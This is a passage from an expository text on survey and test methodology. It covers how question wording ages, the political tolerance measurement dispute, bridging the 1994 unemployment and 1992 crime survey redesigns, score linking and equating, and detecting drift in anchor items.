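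Questions can also become harder as they age. Haertel quotes objectives NAEP published in 1970 that expected 17-year-olds to know "slide rule computation" in mathematics and mentioned library card catalogues in reading. A pupil today who can't use a slide rule may be just as good at mathematics as one who could in 1970. NAEP's governing board left science out of the 2004 wave of the long-term series because the content was seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements.

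NAEP's analysts check for such changes. In 1994, when the long-term reading test was essentially unchanged, they found that 3 of its 195 items were functioning differently than before and treated them as new. But like the invariance tests, this check would miss a drift that affected all the items in the same way.

Kolen also describes a more radical objection from the statistician Harvey Goldstein, who doubted that an absolute trend would mean much over a long period, because some items will become easier and others harder. He suggested tracking differences between groups instead, such as the gap between boys and girls in science. This would remove any drift that affected both groups equally. It would not help if, for example, boys had watched more news coverage of acid rain than girls, because the gap on that item would have widened without any change in what either group learned at school.

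The same uncertainty affects questions about habits. K-12 Dive (2026) reports that 37% of 9-year-olds said in 2025 that they read for fun almost every day, down from 53% in 1984. Children may well read less than they used to, but some now spend much of the evening reading stories and messages on a screen, and it is unclear whether they count this as reading for fun.

### The dispute over political tolerance

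The best-known challenge to fixed wording concerns political tolerance. In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer had interviewers ask Americans about the civil liberties of communists, atheists and other unpopular people, such as whether a communist should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community. Tolerant answers became more and more common as later surveys, including the General Social Survey, repeated his questions, and many researchers concluded that Americans had become more tolerant.

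John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus objected in 1979 that the questions measured tolerance only for respondents who disliked the group. Heterodox Academy, an American association of academics, gives their definition of tolerance as a willingness to permit the expression of ideas or interests "that one opposes". Someone who is indifferent to communism isn't showing tolerance by letting a communist speak. If communists and atheists had simply become less disliked since the 1950s, more respondents would have given tolerant answers without anyone becoming more tolerant.

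A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that in both waves, 30% of people who oppose communists would let one speak, and 90% of everyone else would. If 90% of the public opposes communists in the first wave, 36% of the public gives the tolerant answer. If only 60% opposes them in the second wave, the figure rises 18 points to 54%, even though people are no more willing than before to hear someone they oppose.

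Sullivan and his colleagues proposed a different measure. Each respondent first chose the group they liked least from a list that included groups on the left and the right, then answered questions about that group's rights. The wording therefore varied from person to person, but everyone was answering about a group they opposed. Their later book, *Political Tolerance and American Democracy*, concludes that intolerance in America was probably as great as it had ever been and that only its targets had changed.

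That conclusion goes further than the measure can support. Nobody had asked Americans about their least-liked groups in 1954, so there was no earlier score to compare with the new one. The method also has a comparability problem. Everybody has a least-liked group, but one person may detest it while another finds it mildly irritating. If political hostility grew over twenty years, people would give less tolerant answers about their least-liked group, even if they were as tolerant as before of groups they disliked to the same degree.

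Sullivan and his colleagues based their measure on the idea that Americans directed their intolerance at many different groups, a pattern they called pluralistic intolerance. James Gibson challenged this idea. His *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) found that the people who supported repression of left-wing groups also supported repression of right-wing groups. This suggests that intolerance is to some extent a general disposition, and that Stouffer's questions about a few named groups could still identify the less tolerant respondents in a single year. But it doesn't show that the trend in those answers measures a change in tolerance. Answers about communists could remain closely correlated with answers about other groups while the average rose because people disliked communists less. In the factor model, the loading would stay the same while the intercept changed.

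The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about the causes of tolerance. Bobo and Licari (1989) note that Stouffer and later researchers found that education was an important influence, but that more recent work, including that of Sullivan and his colleagues, had questioned this. If educated people merely dislike communists and atheists less, they would look more tolerant on Stouffer's questions than they are.

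Stouffer's series did record a real but narrower change. An atheist who wanted to give a public lecture faced less opposition in the 1970s than in 1954, whether the audience had become more tolerant or had stopped minding atheism. To show that people had become more tolerant, the surveys needed to ask in each wave whether the respondent opposed the group. Researchers could then have tracked opponents' answers separately. Even this would have required care, because the people who still opposed communists in the 1970s may have been the most hostile of those who had opposed them in 1954.

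### Ageing words in the General Social Survey

The designers of the General Social Survey have kept most of their questions for decades, but they have had to deal with outdated wording. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) follows one of the survey's oldest sets of questions, on whether government spending in various areas is too much, too little or about right. One of the original items was "halting the rising crime rate". In a year when crime was falling, the item referred to a rise that wasn't happening, and respondents had to guess whether to answer about crime in general or about a rise they might not believe in.

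Replacing the item would have broken the series, so in 1984 the designers began to divide the sample at random, giving some respondents the original wording and others a new one, in this case "law enforcement". Smith (1999), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998*, lists other pairs, such as "improving and protecting the environment" and "the environment". The longer version names a goal that few people would reject, so it may well attract more support for spending.

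The most famous pair is "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* compares the answers from the 2010 survey and finds the difference its title describes. One explanation, from the survey's long-time director Tom Smith, is that "welfare" reminds people of wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients. Other words show similar effects. In American polls from around 1980, 46% of people had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but only 29% in "professors". A researcher who replaced one of these words with the other partway through a series would see a large shift in opinion that had not happened.

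Repeating a split-sample experiment in every wave shows whether the effect of a word is changing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of respondents say the government spends too little on welfare and 60% say it spends too little on assistance to the poor. Some years later the figures are 20% and 60%. Since support for helping the poor has held steady, the fall probably reflects something about the word "welfare" or the programmes it brings to mind. If both figures had fallen by ten points, a change in attitudes would be the more natural explanation, although both phrases could have acquired worse associations at the same time.

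Dividing the sample makes each estimate less precise. With 1,500 respondents in a wave, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points under simple random sampling. With 750 respondents in each half, that rises to about 1.8 points. A change in the gap between the two wordings depends on four of these half-sample figures, two from each wave, so it would have to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two waves are therefore seldom enough to detect a gradual change in a word's meaning. The General Social Survey has repeated the comparison for decades, which helps.

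The designers sometimes changed the name for a group of people to keep a question's meaning the same. The survey's codebook prints several questions on race with the alternatives "Negroes/Blacks/African-Americans". In the early 1970s, many respondents would have taken "Negroes" as an ordinary term. An interviewer who used it today would sound either very old-fashioned or hostile, and respondents might react to the interviewer instead of the question. Updating the name assumes that the new term means to respondents now what the old one meant then. The designers could test part of that assumption by dividing the sample between the two terms, but only while both were still acceptable.

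### How many computers does the office employ?

An extreme case shows what fixed wording can and cannot do. Suppose a survey asks businesses, "How many computers does your office employ?" in 1940 and again in 1990, and an insurance company answers 12 both times. In 1940 a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living, but by 1990 the word meant a machine.

The company has replaced twelve clerks with twelve machines, but the survey, which kept its wording identical as the maxim requires, records no change. If the survey was meant to count people who calculate for a living, the right answers might be 12 and 0. If it was meant to measure how much calculation the office could do, the second answer should be far larger than the first.

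No check within a single wave would reveal the problem. Respondents in both 1940 and 1990 understood the question easily, so an interviewer who asked them to explain it in their own words would have found no confusion. The factor model can't be used either, because there is only one item. The problem would be worst in the middle of the series. In 1960 an office with ten human calculators and one machine could reasonably have answered 10, 1 or 11, and the average across offices would have mixed all three.

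To measure this change, the researcher has to reword the question, or else must have described the thing to be counted from the start instead of relying on its name. For example, "How many people does your office employ mainly to do calculations?" would have meant nearly the same thing in both years, and a separate question could have counted the machines.

Stouffer's questions also failed, but a dictionary would not have revealed the problem, as it would have with "computer". "Communist" still referred to much the same people in the 1970s as in 1954. But if Sullivan and his colleagues were right, respondents felt differently about those people, which changed whether letting them speak was a sign of tolerance.

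### When to keep an item and when to retire it

Fixed wording works best over short intervals and for questions about concrete things. "Did anyone break into your home in the past twelve months?" should mean much the same from one decade to the next, whereas the meaning of "Is your neighbourhood safe?" depends on what people have come to expect. Questions that include a definition, as the AI expert surveys' question about HLMI does, are also likely to stay comparable for longer, though respondents still have to interpret the definition. Keeping an item's wording fixed is safer when the survey has other items on the same subject, because researchers can then test it for invariance.

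Researchers should retire an item when its main term has come to refer to something else, as "computer" did, or when it assumes something that is no longer true, such as that crime is rising. They should also retire it when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 97% of pupils already get a question right, that figure can rise by only three points. An item like Stouffer's question about communists is a harder case, but it may be worth keeping for the narrow trend it still measures if researchers stop describing the result as a trend in tolerance.

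Statistical checks can help analysts choose which items to examine. Kolen notes that NAEP's analysts excluded items from the long-term series if they were very difficult, if they fitted the item response model poorly or if their estimated parameters had changed greatly. But he warns that it can be difficult to separate a change in an item from a change in what pupils know. Suppose schools start to teach fractions much better, and the test has one question on fractions. That question will become easier relative to the rest of the test, and an analyst who removes it for that reason will remove some of the improvement the test was supposed to detect.

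A large shift is therefore a reason to investigate an item, but not sufficient reason to drop it. The shift in the acid rain item had a plausible explanation outside the test, because the topic had become news. Without such an explanation, it is safer to report the trend both with and without the item. As with response shift, researchers should decide what would justify dropping an item before they see which way it has moved.

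## Issuing new versions and running them alongside the old

Any change to the wording, items, instructions or scoring rule of an instrument, such as a questionnaire, creates a new *version* of it, even if its name stays the same. Researchers then have to decide what to do with the scores they already have. If they used both versions for a time, they can *splice* the two sets of scores into one continuous series. Or they can announce that scores from before and after the change are not comparable. This is a *declared break*, which usually appears on a chart as a gap in the line.

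It is better to build a bridge between versions before abandoning the old one. NAEP's staff built theirs only in 1988, two years after the redesigned reading test produced its puzzling results. The agencies behind two other American surveys planned bridges in advance in the early 1990s, but one still got the wrong answer at first.

### The unemployment survey of 1994

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. Its questions hardly changed between 1967 and 1994, and some became out of date, as *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes. Under the manual, interviewers had to ask anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the previous week "keeping house or something else".

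The word "layoff" had changed meaning too. Most Americans once used it as government statisticians do, for people who are waiting for their employer to call them back. By the late 1980s most people used it for losing a job permanently. To keep the concept the same, the designers reworded the questionnaire to ask whether the employer had given people a date for returning to work, or at least some indication that they would be recalled within six months.

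To measure the effect of the redesign, the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a parallel survey from July 1992 to December 1993. Each month, interviewers used laptop computers to ask the new questions in a separate sample of about 12,000 households, while the main survey continued with the old questions. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb report in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that the parallel survey's unemployment rate in 1993 averaged half a percentage point higher than the official one. The Bureau put the unrounded figure at 0.45 points. Half a point was more than half a million people, so the old questions seemed to have been missing a good deal of unemployment.

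In January 1994 the Bureau swapped the questions used in the two samples. The main survey adopted the new questions, and the parallel sample used the old ones until May. The parallel survey continued to show more unemployment than the main one, although it should have shown less if the new questions raised the rate.

Polivka and Miller concluded that something about the parallel survey itself raised the rate, whichever questions the interviewers used. If *p* is this effect and *m* is the effect of the new questions and procedures, the parallel survey's rate exceeded the official one by *p* + *m* before the switch and by *p* − *m* afterward, when the main survey used the new method. Half the sum of these two amounts is *p*, and half their difference is *m*. The full calculation used twenty months of data and accounted for three-quarters of the households staying in the sample from one month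 to the next. It put *p* at 0.41 points and *m* at only 0.079, with a standard error of 0.076, so the new method may have had no effect on the overall rate.

Several things could explain the parallel survey effect. Its sample had a different design, and supervisors said in focus groups that its interviewers had fewer households to handle and so had more time to pursue people who had not responded. Polivka and Miller had to assume that each method worked the same way before and after the switch, because otherwise they would have had more unknown effects than differences to estimate them from. Answering one questionnaire might also have changed how households answered the other. But a separate estimate, based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, also put the effect of the change at about 0.08 points, which makes the revised figure more convincing.

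The overall effect was small, but the effects on some groups were large. The share of unemployed people classified as returning to the job market rose by about 8 percentage points from 24.6%, partly because the definition had changed. For men aged 65 or older, the new method multiplied the unemployment rate by 1.69. Retired people had complained that the old interview was irritating. The new one asked them directly whether they wanted a job, which may have identified some who were looking for one.

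The Bureau did not revise its official published series, but Polivka and Miller supplied adjustment factors for researchers who wanted to compare the years before and after 1994.

### The crime survey of 1992

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks about 100,000 Americans a year whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported to the police. A review in the 1970s found that people forgot some incidents and left out others because they weren't sure those counted. The designers added more prompts. The old questions included "Did anyone beat you up, attack you, or hit you with something". The new ones covered any attack, threat or use of force "by anyone at all", with an instruction to mention incidents even if the respondent was not certain they were crimes. They also asked explicitly about rape and other unwanted sexual activity, including with someone the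 respondent knew well.

From January 1992 to June 1993, half of the sample answered the old version and half answered the new one. *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor, 1997) compared the two halves for 1992.

| Crime | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 32.1 | 47.8 | +49% |
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | +157% |
| Assault | 25.5 | 40.0 | +57% |
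| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | Not statistically significant |
| Property crime | 264.5 | 325.3 | +23% |

The rates are per 1,000 people, or per 1,000 households for property crime. Without the overlap, violent crime would have appeared to rise by half in a single year. Because half the sample still answered the old questions, the government could keep publishing year-to-year changes from comparable data while it introduced the new questions.

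The differences are largest for the kinds of incident that respondents were probably unsure about. The new version raised the measured rate of violence by about 40% when the offender was a stranger and about 80% when the victim knew the offender. It raised the rate of violent crime by about 30% for crimes that victims had reported to the police and about 80% for those they had not. The rate of robbery, which almost everyone recognises as a crime, hardly changed. This pattern suggests that the new questions picked up incidents that the old ones had missed, though the greater use of computer-assisted telephone interviews may also have contributed.

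The *NCVS Resource Guide* from ICPSR, an American archive of social-science data, describes the redesign as a break in the series but notes that the overlap makes it possible to adjust the older figures. The agency warns readers not to compare the raw figures, but an analyst willing to make further assumptions can still join the two series.

### Two series of reading and mathematics scores

A more expensive approach is to run two series in parallel, as NAEP does, keeping one nearly unchanged and updating the other with the curriculum. The two series date from 1984, when the designers changed the assessment so much that, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, it was unclear whether results could be meaningfully compared with those of earlier cohorts. A smaller version of the original assessment became the Long-Term Trend, which samples pupils by age, and the new one became main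 NAEP, which samples them by grade. NCES's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* states that results from the two can't be compared directly.

Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, compared the rates of progress shown by main NAEP and the older Long-Term Trend test. They adjusted the main NAEP scores to match the starting average and spread of the Long-Term Trend scores, then fitted a straight line to each series for the years from about 1990 to 2009. In elementary-school mathematics, main NAEP rose by 1.48 points a year and the Long-Term Trend by 0.78. In middle-school mathematics, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. None of the differences in reading was statistically significant, and in elementary-school reading the Long-Term Trend rose faster.

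Both series show that children's mathematics improved, but over ten years the elementary-school gain would be about 15 points on main NAEP and 8 on the other. A plausible explanation is that schools had begun to teach more of what main NAEP tested. However, Beaton and Chromy did not examine the content of the tests, and the two series also sample somewhat different children. If that explanation is right, neither figure is wrong, because pupils had gained more in the mathematics that schools now emphasised than in the mathematics of the 1970s.

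*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) points out that a test can miss progress if its definition of a subject stays the same while the field changes, and that starting a new trend with a new definition can make progress more visible. This is a good reason to update a test, but it also means the choice of version partly determines how much progress the public sees.

Even the stable series, the Long-Term Trend test, changed in 2004. Until then a tape recording paced pupils through the test, and they could answer "I don't know". The new version dropped the tape and that answer option, and added special arrangements for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. As a bridge, one sample took the old version in 2004 and another took the new one. NCES publishes both results for that year, so readers can see how far the trend line shifts. In main NAEP, by contrast, a new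 framework for grade 12 mathematics in 2005 changed the test so much that the results were not comparable with earlier ones, and that series has a declared break.

The Long-Term Trend may be coming to an end. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that pupils will not take it again until 2033. KQED reports that many testing experts think it may have become redundant, since main NAEP now has a 35-year history of its own. But main NAEP adopted new frameworks in 2026, replacing a reading framework from 2004 and a mathematics framework that the National Assessment Governing Board's *2026 NAEP Mathematics Framework* dates to 2006. A stable series is most useful when the other series changes, but the Long-Term Trend will produce no new results for the next several years.

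### Converting an old score to a new one

The simplest way to convert scores is a linear link:

new = α + β·old

Here β (beta) stretches or compresses the old scale, and α (alpha) shifts it up or down. Suppose two schools take both versions of a test. The first scores 30 on the old version and 33 on the new, and the second scores 40 and 45. The gap between them is 10 points on the old version and 12 on the new, so β = 12/10 = 1.2. Using the first school's scores, α = 33 − 1.2 × 30 = −3. An old score of 60 therefore converts to −3 + 1.2 × 60 = 69.

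The new score is 3 points higher than the old one at an old score of 30, and 5 points higher at 40. If the linear link is right, the difference grows to 9 points at 60. Adding the average observed difference of 4 points to every old score would therefore convert 60 to 64, which is 5 points too low.

The link itself may be wrong at 60. Both schools scored well below that, and they can't show whether the relationship is straight, because a straight line fits any two points. A third school that scored 50 on the old version and 57 on the new would support the line. A score of 50 on both would mean the relationship isn't straight.

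Bridges usually involve many people, and each may take only one version. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formula for this case, which matches the averages (μ, mu) and standard deviations (σ, sigma) of the two sets of scores:

new = μ_new + (σ_new/σ_old)(old − μ_old)

The two schools average 35 on the old version and 39 on the new, with standard deviations of 5 and 6, so the formula again gives β = 6/5 = 1.2 and α = 39 − 1.2 × 35 = −3. The formula uses only averages and standard deviations, so different people can take each version as long as they are assigned at random. If the relationship between old and new scores is curved, an analyst can match percentiles instead. An old score higher than 90% of old scores then converts to the new score higher than 90% of new scores.

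Regression, the standard method for predicting one quantity from another, gives the best guess about an individual, but in a spliced series it would make past changes look smaller than they were. Suppose a larger group has the same averages and standard deviations as the two schools, and its scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8. Regression multiplies the linear link's slope by that correlation, giving 0.96 instead of 1.2, and predicts a new score of 63 for someone who scored 60 on the old version. Predicting back from 63 gives an old score of 51, not 60, whereas the linear link converts 60 to 69 and 69 back to 60.

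Polivka and Miller's adjustment factors are special cases of the linear link. Adding a constant assumes that β = 1, and multiplying by a factor assumes that α = 0. For men aged 65 or older, whose unemployment rate in 1993 was 3.2% by the old method, adding their estimate of 1.93 points gives 5.1%, while multiplying by 1.69 gives 5.4%. The choice matters more in years when the old rate was further from its level during the bridge. If the old rate was 5%, the adjusted figures would be 6.9% and 8.5%. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplying for comparisons over long periods, because the correction then depends on the level of the rate. But multiplying also changes the size of every rise and fall in the old series, which adding a constant would not do.

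### Errors that build up over time

Each link is an estimate, and its error affects every comparison across it. When errors are independent, their squares add. If a series contains four links, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of a comparison between the first version and the fifth is

√(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = √9 = 3

This assumes that each β is close to 1, since otherwise later links would stretch or shrink the errors of earlier ones. With a single link, the margin of error from linking would be about 2.9 points, so a rise of 5 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level. With four links, the margin is about 5.9 points, and the same rise could be an artefact of the conversions. Larger samples in the ordinary waves don't reduce this error, because it comes from the bridges.

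Errors with a common cause may not partly cancel the way independent errors do. If each bridge used a separate, better-staffed sample, as the unemployment survey's did, all four links could be wrong in the same direction, and four errors of 1.5 points would add up to 6. Researchers can avoid some of this by bridging a new version directly to the oldest one still in use, as well as to the one just before it. They can also link versions through items common to both, so nobody has to take the whole old test.

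A bridge also measures the difference between two versions only while both are in use. Analysts who use the crime survey's overlap to adjust figures from 1973 must assume that the old questions missed the same proportion of incidents in 1973 as in 1992. If people in 1973 were less likely to think of a husband's violence as a crime, the old questions missed more of it then, and raising the figure by 49% would not be enough. With "layoff", the risk is overcorrection. The old question probably worked better in 1967, when most people still used the word as the statisticians did, so a correction based on answers from the 1990s would adjust for an error that had hardly begun to appear.

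A splice adjusts for a change that researchers made to the instrument, but not for earlier changes in how people understood the old version. Adjusted figures are therefore most reliable for the years just before the two versions ran side by side.

### When two versions are interchangeable

Linking two versions can put them on the same scale without making their scores interchangeable. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, use a stricter concept called *equating*, which has five requirements.

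| Requirement | What it means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both versions measure the same thing | The link matches scores on two different things, and the joined series has no single subject |
| Equal reliability | Chance affects both versions' scores to the same extent | Individual scores are less certain on one version, even if the averages match |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other version and back returns the original | The analyst has made a prediction, not an equating |
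| Equity | People at every level of ability have no reason to prefer either version | Some people gain or lose from the version they happen to take |
| Population invariance | The same link holds for every group | A change in the population can look like a change in the trait |

Analysts need to establish that two versions measure the same construct before converting scores between them, because the arithmetic works even when they don't. For example, an analyst could convert people's heights into salaries by matching the averages and standard deviations of the two, although height and salary measure different things.

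*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical commentary, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. This is often reasonable for an average over thousands of people, since random errors tend to cancel, but less so when there is a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a candidate's true level is 55. If the standard error of a score is 3 points, she has about a 5% chance of passing, but if it is 8 points, her chance is about 27%. A candidate whose true level is 65 has the same chances of failing. The weaker candidate should therefore prefer the less reliable version and the stronger candidate the more reliable one, so unequal reliability also violates equity. In a repeated survey, unequal reliability could change the percentage of people above a threshold without changing the average.

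Population invariance is easier to check than the other requirements because an analyst can estimate the link separately for each group. Dorans and Holland propose measuring the typical difference between the groups' links and the overall link. For example, the overall link might convert an old score of 60 to 69. If the links for two groups of equal size convert it to 67 and 71, the typical difference at that score is 2 points.

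Both government redesigns failed this test. In the crime survey, the new questions raised the estimated rate of violence by about 60% for white respondents and 20% for Black respondents, so an analyst who raised everyone's old figures by 49% would distort the gap between the two groups. Kindermann and colleagues suggest that young Black respondents may have experienced more robbery and other unambiguous crimes, which the old questions already captured. In the unemployment survey, the new method had a much larger effect on older people than on everyone else. As Polivka and Miller note, the redesign could therefore affect the overall unemployment rate as the population ages, even if the labour market stays the same.

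Moses adds a sixth requirement, that both versions be given under the same conditions, and calls the list aspirational because no pair of tests is likely to meet it perfectly. A series that reports only national averages can tolerate some failures to meet these requirements, especially the one for equal reliability. It can also tolerate a link that varies between groups if analysts adjust each group separately, but no such adjustment can make up for a change of construct.

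### Whether a revised measure still measures the same thing

A bridge shows how scores on two versions are related, but researchers still have to decide whether the versions measure the same construct. Philosophers have disagreed about how to decide this since long before either redesign.

The American physicist Percy Bridgman took the strictest view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. A surveyor can measure a room by laying a rod end to end, but has to use light to measure the distance to a mountain. On Bridgman's view these are two concepts of length, and people give them the same name only because the results agree wherever both methods work.

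By Bridgman's standard, every new version of a survey measures a new concept. Researchers could still publish a conversion between versions, but it would only describe how the two sets of numbers correspond, and only over the range where they had tried both. That limit is a useful warning against using a link based on scores of 30 and 40 to convert an old score of 60. But the standard is too strict as a general rule, because NAEP did not create a new concept of reading when it changed the colour of its ink. The standard also makes it hard to say that the new crime survey was better than the old one, because that comparison requires a concept of crime that both surveys were meant to measure.

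Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how a measure can improve without such a definition. People first judged heat by touch, and came to trust early instruments because they broadly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to correct touch, for example when the same water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed with one another much better. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process, in which each standard starts from the one before it and then exposes its faults.

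Some links in this history failed. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, because mercury thermometers did not work at such temperatures. He used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, and concluded that his zero was 1,077.5°F and that each of his degrees equaled 130°F. This is a linear link with α = 1,077.5 and β = 130. Copper melted at 27 on his scale, which converts to about 4,590°F, but its true melting point is about 1,980°F. Scientists discovered the error when several unrelated methods gave results much closer to each other than to his.

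Chang's account supports linking two versions when they roughly agree where the old one worked well and there is an independent explanation for their differences elsewhere. The crime survey does well on both conditions, since its two versions gave almost the same rate for robbery and differed most for incidents that people had been unsure whether to mention. The first estimate of the effect of the unemployment survey's redesign, like Wedgwood's conversion, failed when researchers checked it in other ways. But physicists had many kinds of thermometer and eventually a theory of heat, and copper's melting point stayed the same as the instruments improved. Surveys seldom have independent measures as good as payroll records, and their respondents can change while researchers are improving the questions.

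The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a different objection in 1963. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that philosophers replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, as scientists had done when they moved from "warm" to temperature. Strawson replied that a replacement doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the everyday concept, and that offering one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

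The objection implies that a statistical agency's more precise definition may measure something nobody wanted to know. The agency should ask what people were using the old series to find out. If the new version answers that question better, the agency can link the two series. If it answers a different question, the agency should declare a break and perhaps also rename the series.

The 1994 redesign of the unemployment survey included both kinds of change. The new questions about layoffs restored the meaning statisticians had always intended, so it makes sense to link their results to those from years when respondents still understood the word that way. The redesign also changed the definition of "discouraged workers", people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one. According to Cohany and colleagues, they now had to be available for work and to have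 looked for a job within the past year, or since they last worked if that was more recent. The new definition depends less on what people say they want and is easier to apply consistently. But it excludes someone who gave up looking two years ago, even though that person may be more discouraged than the people it still counts. An analyst could estimate a factor to join the old and new figures, but declaring a break would be more honest to readers who want to know how many people have given up hope of finding work.

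## Carrying unchanged items from one version to the next

The redesigns of the unemployment and crime surveys each needed a period when the old and new questions were both in use. Anchor items, the questions that two versions share, can link the versions without such a period. If last year's reading test and this year's have 20 questions in common, the two groups of pupils don't have to be equally good readers. Researchers use the answers to the shared questions to work out how much of the difference in scores comes from the pupils and how much from the tests.

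### Putting two versions on one scale

The calculation is simplest in the Rasch model, a version of the item response formula in which every item has a discrimination of 1. Because a pupil's chance of success depends only on θ − b, the analyst has to choose a zero point for each version, often the average ability of the pupils who took it. Zero then means the average pupil of the first year on the old scale and of the second year on the new one.

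Suppose the second group is 0.2 units better. A question with a difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale will have a difficulty of 0.3 on the new one, because these pupils find it easier. The same is true of every other anchor that has stayed the same, so the average movement of the anchors gives the distance between the two zeros:

shift = mean(b_old) − mean(b_new)

The analyst adds this shift to every ability and difficulty on the new scale, including the difficulties of questions that appear only in the new version.

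The size of the units may differ too, for instance if the analyst has also set the standard deviation of ability to 1 in each group. The mean-sigma method corrects for this with the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the anchors' difficulties:

A = σ_old/σ_new

B = μ_old − A·μ_new

θ_old = A·θ_new + B

This resembles the linear link for total scores, but μ and σ now describe the difficulties of the same questions in two years rather than people's scores, so the two groups no longer have to be equivalent. Characteristic-curve methods also use the anchors' discriminations, by setting A and B so that the two versions' curves of expected score against ability are as close together as possible.

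Suppose a test has five anchors, with these difficulties:

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Four of the five anchors shift by 0.2, which suggests that the second group is 0.2 units better than the first. Including the fifth raises the mean shift to 0.4, doubling the apparent improvement. Adding 0.2 to the fifth item's new difficulty gives 0 on the old scale, where it used to be 1, so the item has become one unit easier for pupils of the same ability. Psychometricians call such a change *item parameter drift*. If one of *n* anchors drifts by *d* units, the mean shift is wrong by *d*/*n*, so with 20 anchors the same drift would have caused an error of only 0.05.

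The mean-sigma method does even worse here. It gives A = 1.39 and B = 0.55 with all five anchors, but A = 1 and B = 0.2 without the fifth. A pupil at 1 on the new scale converts to 1.94 instead of 1.2, but a pupil at −1 converts to −0.83, very close to the correct −0.8. An analyst who overlooked the drift would report great progress among strong pupils and little among weak ones.

### Finding the anchors that have drifted

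An analyst has to compare an item's old and new difficulties on a common scale to show that it has drifted. But building that scale requires items that have not drifted, so the reasoning is circular. If the analyst had trusted only the fifth anchor, the shift would have been 1.2, the fifth anchor would have looked perfectly stable, and the other four would each have seemed one unit harder than before. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that two such accounts predict exactly the same answers. The analyst can tell from the data that the fifth item moved one unit relative to the others, but not which of them moved.

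The choice of anchor can matter a great deal. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, nearly every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. The paper then uses a rule that compares the patterns of differences under each possible anchor, and the rule selects item 12 instead.

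Many analysts use a procedure called purification. They begin with a provisional set of anchors, remove those that seem to have drifted, recalculate the scale and repeat until the set stops changing. But each round depends on the scale from the round before, and Wallin and Huang warn that a set can stop changing without being stable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, note that several drifted items can hide one another's drift or make stable items appear to have drifted.

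Any solution has to assume something about the pattern of drift. One option is to assume that most anchors are stable and use the median of their differences instead of the mean. In the example, the median is 0.2, the correct shift. Chen and colleagues chose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute drifts. They proved that if the items have equal discriminations, this scale is correct whenever more than half of the items are stable. It can also be correct without a stable majority. For example, the median is still correct if four of ten anchors are stable, three have become easier and three have become harder.

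The other option is to assume that the drifts average to zero, as the plain mean shift requires. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are stable and the other two have become easier by 0.6 and 0.8. The median drift is zero, which gives the right scale. The mean drift is 0.28, so an analyst who used it would overestimate the second group's ability by 0.28 units.

The median shift across anchors is safer than the mean when a few items drift, but it fails more suddenly. Suppose there are 20 anchors and 5 become one unit easier. The mean shift is wrong by 0.25, while the median is correct. If 11 become one unit easier, the mean is wrong by 0.55 and the median by the full unit, so under the median the nine stable anchors look like the ones that drifted.

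Researchers test these methods by adding drift to simulated data, so that they know which items a method should find. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kopf and others that found that when some anchors have drifted, the analysis flags more stable items by mistake and misses more drifted ones. According to Wallin and Huang, how well the selection procedures perform depends on how many items drift, how far, and whether they drift in the same direction. As with partial invariance, though, a simulation can't show which pattern of drift a real series has.

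Small drifts are also hard to detect in individual items. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examines data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, in which the median item had 48 answers spread over ten periods. With so few answers, an item's success rate would have to rise from 50% to 92% between consecutive periods for the change to be statistically detectable. Detecting a drift of 0.05 units per period, which would raise a 50% success rate by just over one percentage point, would take roughly 100,000 answers per item.

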